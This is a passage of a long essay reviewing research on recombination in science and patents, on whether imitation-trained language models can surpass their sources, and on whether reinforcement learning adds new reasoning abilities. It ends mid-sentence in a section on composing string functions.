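The best papers by this standard have a conventional core and a few unusual pairings. Uzzi's team emphasises the mixture, but the two features seem to be separate advantages that some papers happen to have together. Unusual pairings go with about 3.3 more hits per 100 papers, and a conventional core with about 3.8 more, whether or not the papers also have the other feature.

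The pattern recurred across decades and fields, and papers with unusual pairings had an advantage whether they had one author, two or more. But this correlation may arise because good researchers both read more widely and write better papers. In that case, adding an unusual reference to a mediocre paper would not improve it.

An average hit rate is also an imperfect input for the growth models. If society uses only its best idea, as in Kortum's model, a risky kind of combination can be worth more than a safe kind with a better average. Suppose familiar combinations average 10 on a quality scale, with a standard deviation of 5, while unfamiliar ones average 8, with a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, about one in 30,000 familiar combinations will score above 30, compared with about one in 70 unfamiliar ones.

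Lee Fleming's 2001 study of 17,264 US patents is the classic evidence that unfamiliar combinations have more variable results. Singh and Fleming later found, in a sample of over 500,000 patents, that those spanning more categories varied more in how many citations they received. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, object to findings of this kind because quantities with a higher average usually vary more too. If wide combinations get more citations on average, that alone could explain the larger spread.

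Journal pairs are a crude stand-in for ideas. In *CHIMERA*, Sternlicht and Hope (2026) instead look for combinations that authors describe in words. They trained a language model on a few hundred hand-labelled abstracts, ran it on abstracts of AI papers from 2019 to 2024, and found 28,164 recombinations. About two-thirds are blends, in which authors fuse two concepts, such as deep learning and archaeological knowledge for dating bronzes. The rest are inspirations, such as a robotic method for exploring unknown terrain that treats the edges of the explored area as sheep and the robots as herding dogs.

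Inspirations cross disciplines 54.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for blends. So AI researchers mostly combine components from their own area, though they often look further away for the initial idea. An automated judge rated about 80% of the sampled extractions as correct. We can't use the collection to estimate what share of AI research is recombination, because many researchers combine methods without saying so in the abstract, and some who credit the brain or the animal kingdom may have thought of the comparison afterwards.

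Sternlicht and Hope also trained models to fill in the missing half of a recombination, using papers from before 2024, and tested them on later papers. For the best model, training improved the median rank of the true answer from 1,305th to 194th. Five researchers then compared suggestions on 100 examples and found the trained system's suggestions about as helpful as the ideas used in the papers. They judged how inspiring the suggestions were, not whether they worked.

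### Two centuries of patents, and a few decades of drugs

Youn, Strumsky and colleagues studied US patent records from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015). They found that the rate of new combinations stayed constant relative to the rate of refinements, while new technologies appeared at a markedly slower rate. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, puts refinements at about 40% of patents throughout the period. A 2015 summary under the same title from INET Oxford, the research institute where Youn worked, dates the slowdown to the 1870s and adds that most innovation since then has come from recombination, even with the arrival of information technology and biotechnology.

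If this is right, inventors can keep finding new combinations for more than a century with few new parts. That is encouraging for recombination, but it fits poorly with Jones's recipes model, where the number of ingredients has to grow exponentially, unless earlier combinations count as ingredients. The method probably overstates how much of invention is recombination. A new code appears only when the patent office recognises a new category, so even an invention that astonished specialists could be recorded as a new pairing of old codes.

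*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) studies how firms recombine physical parts, the functional groups in patented anti-allergic drugs. Functional groups are clusters of atoms that largely determine how a small-molecule drug behaves. Teng classified the drugs by whether they contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of known groups, and 13% introduced a new group. Recombination became more common over time. In 35% of all new drugs, a firm combined groups it had already used, and in another 44% it adopted at least one group that another firm had introduced.

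New groups were rarer but apparently more valuable. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new group raised the firm's share price more when it patented them, and later patents cited them more. In a growth model that Teng fitted to these data, removing recombination would cut growth by 80% in the short run and eventually stop it. The long-run result depends on the assumption that a firm's discoveries will increasingly be groups that another firm already has. That assumption makes new groups scarce, and recombination is the model's only other source of growth.

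Teng's parts are also small. A functional group is more like a word than an idea that specialists would credit to someone. Although 79% of drugs contain only known groups, that figure doesn't measure how much insight it took to arrange them. The higher value of the 13% with new groups is better evidence, because it suggests that even at this scale a new part adds something that rearrangement usually doesn't.

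### The case for replacement

Linzhuo Li, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu, who raised the statistical objection above, make the most sustained case against recombination. *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?* (2024) argues that a breakthrough does an older idea's job better than the older idea did, and that combining ideas from distant fields makes this harder. A microwave oven with a built-in television would be creative and perhaps useful, but it wouldn't replace the microwave for cooking or the television for watching programmes.

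To test this, they took disruptive papers from a set of 34.8 million and compared each with its most influential reference. The two belonged to the same field in 48% of cases, 24 times the rate expected by chance. In the 2025 study of 41 million papers, the figure for highly disruptive and highly cited papers is 52%. That is 37 times the chance rate of about 1.4%, which is the probability that two papers share a field if each gets two labels at random from a list of 292.

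This is a poor baseline, because scientists mostly cite their own field whether or not their work disrupts it. A fairer comparison is with papers that are not disruptive. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) measures how similar 136,831 highly cited papers are in topic to their most-cited references. Similarity is high for strongly disruptive papers and for those at the opposite extreme, which extend earlier work without replacing it, and lowest for papers in the middle. Among papers with positive disruption scores, similarity rises by 29 percentiles from the least to the most disruptive, after adjusting for field, date and other factors. So replacement does tend to happen within a topic, but the 24-fold and 37-fold figures greatly exaggerate how distinctive this is.

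Papers with a wider knowledge span tend to be less disruptive, in every broad discipline, period and team size. In the 2025 studies, more atypical papers also tend to be less disruptive. The interpretation given there is that atypical papers carry a dominant idea into new topics, while disruptive papers replace a dominant idea within its topic.

People who combine knowledge widely may simply differ from people who disrupt, so Li and colleagues compared 3,382 papers with later versions of themselves, such as a preprint and the journal article it became. Authors and topic stay the same, and each version collects its own citations. When the later version had a wider span, it tended to be less disruptive than the earlier one. In the 2025 studies, each extra point of atypicality lowers the disruption index by 0.0009. A 20-point rise is large, since only 5% of papers score above 23.4, and it would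 lower the index by 0.018.

The comparison has a serious flaw, because later versions often have longer reference lists. One paper on stock prices went from 18 references to 33. Suppose each paper that cites it has a 2% chance of also citing any given reference on its list. With 18 references, 30.5% of the citing papers will cite at least one of them, and with 33 references, 48.7% will. Leaving aside papers that cite only the references, the disruption index falls from 0.39 to 0.03, even though the idea is the same. Adding references also tends to widen the knowledge span, since the largest distance on a list can't shrink when the list grows. Longer lists could therefore produce the whole result even if combining and replacing don't conflict.

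Lin and Wu had found the opposite in an earlier study with Evans. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) reports that 61% of highly atypical papers were disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional ones. The study used the median z-score, so a paper counted as highly atypical only if most of its pairings were unusual, which was true of just 2.3% of papers. Li and colleagues say that the earlier study blurred novelty with a lack of conventionality, and they use the 10th percentile instead.

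Both results could be correct. Papers that are unusual throughout may start something new, while papers with a few unusual pairings may mostly apply a known method to a new subject. If so, we can't conclude that wide combination generally prevents disruption. The effects are also tiny. The correlation in the earlier study had a magnitude of 0.05, so typicality accounts for 0.25% of the variation in disruption.

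### Whether disruption means breakthrough

The argument against recombination also depends on the disruption index identifying breakthroughs. The best evidence that it does is a survey in which 20 scientists named 190 papers as either disruptive or developmental. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21 on the index, which is in the top few percent of all papers, and the developmental ones averaged −0.011. Given one paper of each kind, the index scores the disruptive one higher 83% of the time.

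But the survey asked scientists to distinguish between two kinds of contribution, not between great and ordinary papers, and many great papers have low scores. The first observation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted 70 years earlier, scores −0.58. David Baltimore's paper showing that genetic information can pass from RNA to DNA scores −0.47, in the bottom 1%. Both discoveries won Nobel Prizes. The draft human genome scores slightly below zero.

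Minor papers can score very well. Li and colleagues mention a 1972 paper that improved a laboratory method for identifying the chemical products of lichens, replacing its 1970 version. The paper scores 0.31, in the top 1%, above John Nash's paper on non-cooperative games (0.28) and the paper that introduced simulated annealing, a widely used optimisation method (0.29). *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2023) found a similar mismatch in computer science and physics, where highly disruptive papers get more citations than average but highly cited papers are not especially disruptive.

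Even a great paper can score high without replacing an older idea. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation scores 0.71, and its most-cited reference is Kurt Gödel's paper on incompleteness. Gödel's theorems are still true and people still teach them. Later authors cited Turing without Gödel because they were interested in computation.

Missing data can also distort disruption scores. If a database records no references for a paper, it can't count any later work as citing both the paper and its references, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that this had badly affected a well-known 2023 study by Park, Leahey and Funk, which reported that science had become steadily less disruptive. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers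 with a score of exactly 1 from the study's histograms, but the averages still included them. In another database with the same pattern, 97% of such papers had no recorded references.

Holst and colleagues looked up the originals for a random sample and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. Missing references are more common in the data for older papers, which makes those papers look more disruptive. Without the perfect scores, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents. Randomly rewiring the citations produced nearly the same decline as the real data.

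This error cannot directly explain the link between atypicality and disruption, because a paper with no recorded references has no journal pairs and so no atypicality score. Incomplete reference lists could still distort both measures. The error matters more for the motivation of the 2025 studies, which treat declining disruption as a sign that recombination is failing to produce breakthroughs. They also argue that breakthroughs should have multiplied as the number of possible combinations grew, but Weitzman's model does not predict this once testing becomes the bottleneck.

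### Replacing an idea with known parts

Even if breakthroughs usually replace an older idea, recombination could still produce them. Atypicality and knowledge span measure how far apart a paper's sources are, not whether the paper combines anything. A mathematics paper that joins two known results from the same journal recombines them, but it would score as entirely conventional on both measures. Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination. Their evidence, if it holds up, counts only against the idea that distant combinations are the ones that matter.

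Two other studies, both cited by Li and colleagues, give some support to this narrower claim. In Kaplan and Vakili's study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents, patents that started new topics came more often from search within a field than from search across fields. In Fontana and colleagues' study of 230,000 physics papers, two common novelty measures, including atypicality, were good at detecting interdisciplinary papers but not papers that won Nobel Prizes.

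A distant combination can bring a tool from elsewhere to a job that something else already does. The microwave with a television is a poor model of distant combination because it joins two products that do different jobs and keeps both jobs. Edison's lighting network, by contrast, competed directly with the gas lighting whose distribution system it copied. In science, simulated annealing took a method that physicists had developed in 1953 to simulate matter, added a gradual cooling schedule, and applied it to optimisation problems in engineering and computing. Li and colleagues list simulated annealing as a case of replacement, yet its atypicality score is 17.36, well above zero.

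Two of their other cases are even more atypical. The 1998 paper by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz on small-world networks, in which any two members are only a few links apart, scores 46.09, and a 1992 paper on making materials with tiny regular pores scores 54.26. Only 1% of papers score above 43. *Innovation by Displacement* gives atypicality scores for 17 breakthroughs in all, nominated by scientists or chosen by the editors of *Nature*, and eight score above zero. Among all papers, the share above zero rose from nearly 20% in 1965 to over 50% in 2020. Seventeen papers are too few to show much, but they don't suggest that breakthroughs avoid unusual combinations.

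Li and colleagues infer from their results that systems such as ChatGPT are good at extending knowledge but poorly suited to replacing dominant ideas. This is a conjecture, because their data describe papers rather than the abilities of AI systems. They say AI might do better if developers optimised it to displace ideas. Automated AI research already comes close to that, because an agent trying to lower a model's training loss is looking for something that does the same job as the current method but better, and it can use known parts from anywhere. Their list of replacements includes the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

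New work may also replace old work unusually easily in AI research, since many of the field's results are methods. Li and colleagues had a language model sort highly cited papers into theories, methods and findings. The methods averaged 0.032 on the disruption index and the theories 0.013, perhaps because it is easier to show that one method outperforms another than that one theory does. It is less clear which kind lasts longer. In June 2025 the same researchers concluded that methods are harder to displace than theories, based on the age of displaced works when their successors appeared. By December they had concluded that theories last longer, based on lists of the most-cited papers in successive decades.

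### The combinations that failed

Citation data leave out most attempts to combine ideas because they cover only published papers. Uzzi's hit rate of 9.11% is the share of published papers of a certain kind that became hits, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Suppose laboratories try 10,000 distant combinations and 1,000 close ones, and each group produces 100 papers. The two kinds will look equally common in journals, although close combinations led to papers ten times as often. Patents can also leave out nearly all attempts. In drug discovery, according to Teng, firms may screen up to millions of molecules, and only a few get far enough to be patented.

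Researchers also choose which combinations to try, so published papers leave out the ones that seemed silly, some of which may have been good. An AI system with different judgement would try a different mix, so its success rate might be higher or lower than the rate in the human literature.

Reference lists are also an incomplete record of where an idea came from. Uzzi's team notes that Isaac Newton presented the laws of gravitation in conventional geometry, although the newly invented calculus had been important in developing them. The published text therefore left out one of the most important ideas behind his theory. Authors today may likewise leave out a distant source of inspiration, or add references because a reviewer asked for them.

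Papers and patents therefore don't show the chance that an attempted combination succeeds, which is the figure Weitzman's model requires. Automated research could make this figure much easier to obtain, because the software that runs an agent can log every experiment, including those that nobody would have published.

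## Whether a model trained to imitate can surpass its sources

Controlled training experiments can test whether a model trained on papers could outdo the people who wrote them. We can't learn this from papers and patents alone, which record what people did with earlier ideas.

### The case for a ceiling

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gives the simplest argument that a model trained to imitate can't surpass its sources. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal that would make one answer right and another wrong. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver argue that the most valuable discoveries lie beyond what people currently understand, so human data can't contain them. Sutton does expect machines to surpass people, but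 by learning from the results of their own actions.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that a language model writes one word at a time, so small errors build up. If each word has a 0.1% chance of taking an answer irretrievably off course, a 1,000-word answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer less than once in 20,000 tries. This calculation assumes that the model can never repair a mistake. Current systems often can, especially when they can run code or a proof checker. LeCun also thinks that text is too poor a source for learning how the physical world works.

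Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued both sides. In 2023 he told Patel that a good enough text predictor might surpass people, because one could ask it what an imaginary person with much greater insight would do. In a second interview in November 2025, he said that models generalise inadequately and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform their abilities. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

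Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack abduction, the ability to propose a new explanation. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Einstein had too few observations to arrive at general relativity by induction, and deduction couldn't have produced the theory's axioms because it starts from axioms. Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them, but considers it "structurally incapable" of proposing them. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems a physically consistent model of the world, learned from more than text.

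The history is more convincing than the conclusion about AI. Even if Einstein did not generalise from data about gravity, a language model generalises from text that includes many cases of scientists proposing explanations, so it may have learned something about how to propose them. Whether its proposals are good is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed since Zahavy wrote in January 2026. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on a feature in *Nature*, in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT regards this as real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

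### Why exact imitation cannot win

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves one version of the ceiling for a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts who all answer the same kinds of question equally often. The model's probability of giving any answer is the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. If three chess players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model finds it 60% of the time.

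But developers can adjust a model's probabilities with a setting called temperature (τ), which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%. At a temperature of 1, it plays them in those proportions. At 0.5, it plays the first move 69% of the time, and at 0.1, 98% of the time. Near zero, the choice is in effect a vote among the model's sources, because the model almost always plays the move that the largest share of them would have played.

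A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose five players each find the right move in 60% of positions, there is only one tempting wrong move, and the players make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right about 68% of the time. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if all the players go wrong in the same 40% of positions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no matter how many players vote.

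Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can surpass a single source. If an expert usually makes the best choice but sometimes picks at random, the best choice is still the most common one, and sampling at a low temperature removes the random picks. A model can surpass a group of experts with different strengths in the same way. Suppose one player plays perfectly in half of all positions, another plays perfectly in the other half, and each chooses randomly among ten moves elsewhere. Each finds the best move 55% of the time. In any position, their average gives the best move a probability of 55% and each of the other nine moves 5%, so a model that always plays the most probable move never makes a mistake.

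### Chess players who lose to their imitator

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess website whose records for ten months of 2023 contain about a billion games. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. It received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next character. To measure each model's strength, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

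At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the low temperature prevented a serious blunder.

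The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. They measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in common positions, and found that the spread narrowed from the 1000 data to the 1300 data and again to the 1500 data. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. This explanation is plausible, but three models are not enough to confirm it. A small model that plays without seeing the board may struggle to get past 1500, whatever data it learns from.

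If the explanation is right, a model trained to imitate the best researchers may not surpass them by much. Removing careless errors helps most when the sources make many of them, and the best researchers may be wrong mainly because of gaps in what their whole field understands. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

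### Selecting and combining what experts know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways for a model to surpass its sources besides removing their errors. They tested all three on a large network of facts about fictional people, places and organisations, which no model could have learned beforehand. Simulated experts, each with a partly wrong copy of the network, wrote paragraphs like those a person might write about a familiar subject. The researchers trained models on these paragraphs and checked how many of the true facts the models could complete.

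Removing errors, which Abreu and colleagues call skill denoising, requires the experts' mistakes to be independent. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right but made random mistakes, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer can be the most common one even if far fewer than half the experts give it, as long as the wrong answers are scattered widely enough. But at a sampling temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

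Skill selection can work even if most people share the same misconception, as long as people write more about what they know than about what they don't. Suppose nine amateurs share a wrong answer to a legal question and one lawyer knows the right one. If each writes about it once, the wrong answer outnumbers the right one by nine to one. If the lawyer instead writes about it twenty times, the right answer is more common.

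In the experiment, the simulated experts specialised in different parts of the network, and the researchers varied how closely they kept to their specialities. With enough experts, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their specialities. The theorem about exact imitation does not cover this kind of selection, because it assumes that all experts are equally likely to answer any given question. If two experts each know a different half of a subject and write only about that half, a perfect imitator gets everything right at any temperature.

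The third way, skill generalization, comes closest to recombination. No single expert knows the answer, but different experts know its parts. One might know which company a person works for, and another which city that company is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples that each joined facts within one expert's speciality. They then asked it to join facts from different specialities. It succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, although it could recall nearly all the separate facts. Accuracy rose steadily with more joined examples in training, and rewording the separate facts in varied ways raised it to 37%.

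Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns one hard combination into two easy lookups. So a model can contain all the parts of an answer and still fail to combine them, and part of the remedy may be simply to let it work in steps. But these combinations are much easier than research, because the question already specifies which two relations to follow, whereas a researcher has to work out which of thousands of known results belong together.

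Abreu and colleagues leave out a fourth possibility, skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. Research sometimes needs this. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem yet, so voting and selection can't supply it directly, but they can make the search for it more reliable. If a proof has 20 steps and a researcher gets each right 95% of the time, the whole proof will be right 36% of the time. At 99% a step, that rises to 82%. A model that makes fewer mistakes than any specialist, in every speciality at once, might reach results that no specialist has reached, even though someone could have done each step.

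A majority vote among sources won't help if the obstacle is an assumption they all share. In 1900 nearly all physicists assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone, and a vote among them would have confirmed it.

### Models that stop at a date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether AI can get past such an assumption. 张 reports that in February 2026 he suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several groups have since trained models on old text.

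Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text written before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible period prose about physics without working out how the phenomena were connected.

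Even the one good answer is hard to interpret. According to Hla's notes on a stricter version of the model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version includes some data from after 1900. Another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck introduced energy quanta in December 1900, so a model trained on those texts could have picked up part of the answer.

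Later text can get into these models in many ways. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Despite a filter for anachronisms, it has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can have modern introductions, archives can record the wrong date, and software that converts scanned pages to text can insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used a current AI model to grade talkie's answers during post-training. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period, and an earlier version answered in bulleted lists after this process.

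*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured the leakage by asking several such models about historical events and having another AI model grade the answers. Under the looser of two standards, the models' answers showed knowledge of at most 0.9% of events after their cutoffs. But the models also fail to recall much of their training text. The paper's own model could describe only about 20% of the events before its cutoff, so its training text probably contains more later material than its answers show.

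They traced two leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date periodicals. A library may file every volume of a journal under the year the journal began, so volumes from decades later can pass a 1913 filter. Such leaks are especially bad for Hassabis's test because physicists published their reactions to Einstein in long-established journals.

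The failures are almost as hard to interpret as the successes, because the models are weak. On the harder part of a multiple-choice test of school science, Luo and colleagues' model scored 28% and talkie 36%, where guessing would score about 25%. A current model of only 4 billion weights scored 52%. A system that can barely do school science should not be expected to produce general relativity. The old text these models train on is scarcer than modern text, and much of it is badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that training on uncorrected machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on careful human ones.

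They also report a more modest test that talkie could pass. They showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write more. Its correct answers were all very short programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a small but real generalisation from text that predates digital computers.

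*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends avoiding the leaks by inventing worlds with hidden laws and testing whether AI systems can find them. According to 张, Mullainathan and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but the law of gravity it arrived at differed from one system to the next and was wrong each time. A model can therefore pick up regularities without finding the simple rule behind them. But this model was trained only on orbits, and a language model trained on text about physics might look for a single law from the start.

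### Discoveries made after a modern model's training

Another approach is to ask a capable modern model for things that people recorded after its training ended. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, did this with chemical materials. They further trained two open models on the November 2024 version of a database, then tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. For each test material, the model had to produce the exact formula, given the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed.

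Their theory starts from an old statistical result. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if many facts occur only once in a model's training data, there are probably many more that the data does not contain. A model whose probabilities match the data should therefore give some probability to statements that are not in it. A few of these will be true, and so count as discoveries, while the rest will be hallucinations, or confident falsehoods. If one in ten of the plausible new statements is true, the model will produce nine falsehoods for every discovery.

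The experiments mostly fit the theory. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of training examples whose set of elements appeared only once. As this share rose, both models recovered more of the later materials. In further tests with one of the models, the same happened even when the researchers held the number of different element sets fixed. That model also hallucinated more when the researchers tested it on unseen materials from the older database. Letting it reason for longer raised its success rate but didn't remove the effect. Training on the same examples three or five times removed it, probably because the model began to memorise them.

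These models produced correct formulas that were absent from the data the researchers trained them on, so imitation training doesn't limit a model to repeating what it has seen. But the models were given most of the answer, and the task is exploration of a known space in Boden's terms. A material can also appear in the scientific literature long before it enters a database, so some of the test formulas may not have been new to the models. People had already found every material in the test, so the experiment can't show whether a model would find materials that people would miss.

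Tests closer to full research have been less favourable. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on research problems from 30 papers and reports that they do worse on papers published after their training data ends. It concludes that the agents retrieve and synthesise well but do not yet generalise well enough to drive discovery on their own. Thirty papers is a small sample, some of the training cutoff dates are estimates, and later papers may be harder for other reasons. Still, the drop is what one would expect if the agents succeeded on older papers partly because they had seen the answers.

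### From small models to frontier models

Two of the chess models, though small, outplayed everyone they had learned from, so imitation does not always limit a model to the level of its sources. Anyone who argues that it does in research has to explain why research differs from chess.

Lack of diversity among the best researchers would be a good explanation, and one could test it by asking leading AI researchers to predict the results of the same experiments before anyone runs them. A model that combines their predictions by voting could beat all of them if they tend to be wrong about different experiments, but not if they are wrong about the same ones.

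The sizes of the effects are much less likely to apply to frontier models. How far the chess models surpassed their sources depended on how weak and varied those sources were, and nobody has a comparable measurement for the mix of textbooks, forum posts and research papers that frontier models learn from. Small models' failures are also a poor guide to what larger models can't do. The model that joined facts only 34% of the time had about a billion weights, and the test didn't let it write out its reasoning, which frontier models routinely do.

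Developers train frontier models to imitate existing text, then train them further on scored attempts. If such a model outperforms every human expert at some task, that result alone doesn't show whether imitation would have been enough. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model with its base model on the same problems.

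## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only combines existing ones

Since 2025, researchers have compared many small open models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, and they disagree about what the training does. Some think it only makes a base model's rare successes common, which is the third step of the imitation-ceiling argument. Others think it can teach a model to combine its skills in ways the base model almost never does.

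### Learning from the difference between attempts

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and a verifier scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

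If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a normalized score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt is average, so every normalized score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model therefore learns slowly or not at all from hard problems. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts per visit, it will succeed at least once on about one visit in 13. If it solves the problem only once in 100,000 attempts, that falls to about one visit in 12,500.

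The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell whether training has added anything. A model that is right 1% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, of being right at least once in 256 tries. If training raises its success rate on a single try to 60%, it will seem to have gained a new ability. But the base model would probably have produced a correct answer within 256 tries, so in that sense it could already solve the problem. This is why the dispute is mostly about pass@k for large k.

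### Base models that catch up with their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for the sceptical view. For mathematics, it compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single try, but when both had tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images gave similar results.

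In one of their training runs, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries fell. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given try. It would solve about one problem with a single try at each, and about 92 with 256 tries at each. If training makes the model reliable on 60 of the problems and unable to solve the other 40, it will solve 60 whether it gets one try or 256.

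Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

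With distillation, by contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions outperformed its base model no matter how many tries both had. This fits the idea that new abilities have to come from a teacher.

However, the claim that a base model contains a solution is less informative the more tries the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many tries, even random typing would produce a correct proof. Calling every proof a recombination of letters has the same problem. Their budgets of 128 to 1,024 tries are realistic for competition problems, but less realistic when each try is an experiment. If an experiment costs $10,000, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% cuts the expected cost of a success from $1 million to $20,000.

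The difference is even larger for work with many steps, because gains in reliability at each step multiply. So even if training only makes rare successes common, it could make long research projects feasible for the first time.

### Training that reaches further than sampling

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training was too short, and they leave open whether longer training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and others, argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

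Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed something like this in a small model they trained from scratch on made-up rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. On harder problems, a limit on answer length left the model too little room to write out every step.

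On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries, because it had learned valid shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" into "a" in a single step. For about the first 5,000 rounds of training, the model mostly got better at using the original rules. The shortcuts then began to spread, and they outnumbered ordinary steps after about 12,500 rounds.

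The length limit exaggerates the difference, since the base model might have solved more problems with room to write out every step. Training also included easier problems, and the base model could solve 10 of 16 at the easiest level within 1,024 tries. The model therefore had some successes to learn from, and what it learned carried over to problems the base model never solved.

Another reply is that Yue and colleagues tested skills the base models already had. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, instead taught a model with 8 billion weights 25 simple string functions. One function removes vowels and another doubles every letter, so applying them in that order to "planet" gives "ppllnntt". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct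 answers to problems that apply one function to the result of another.

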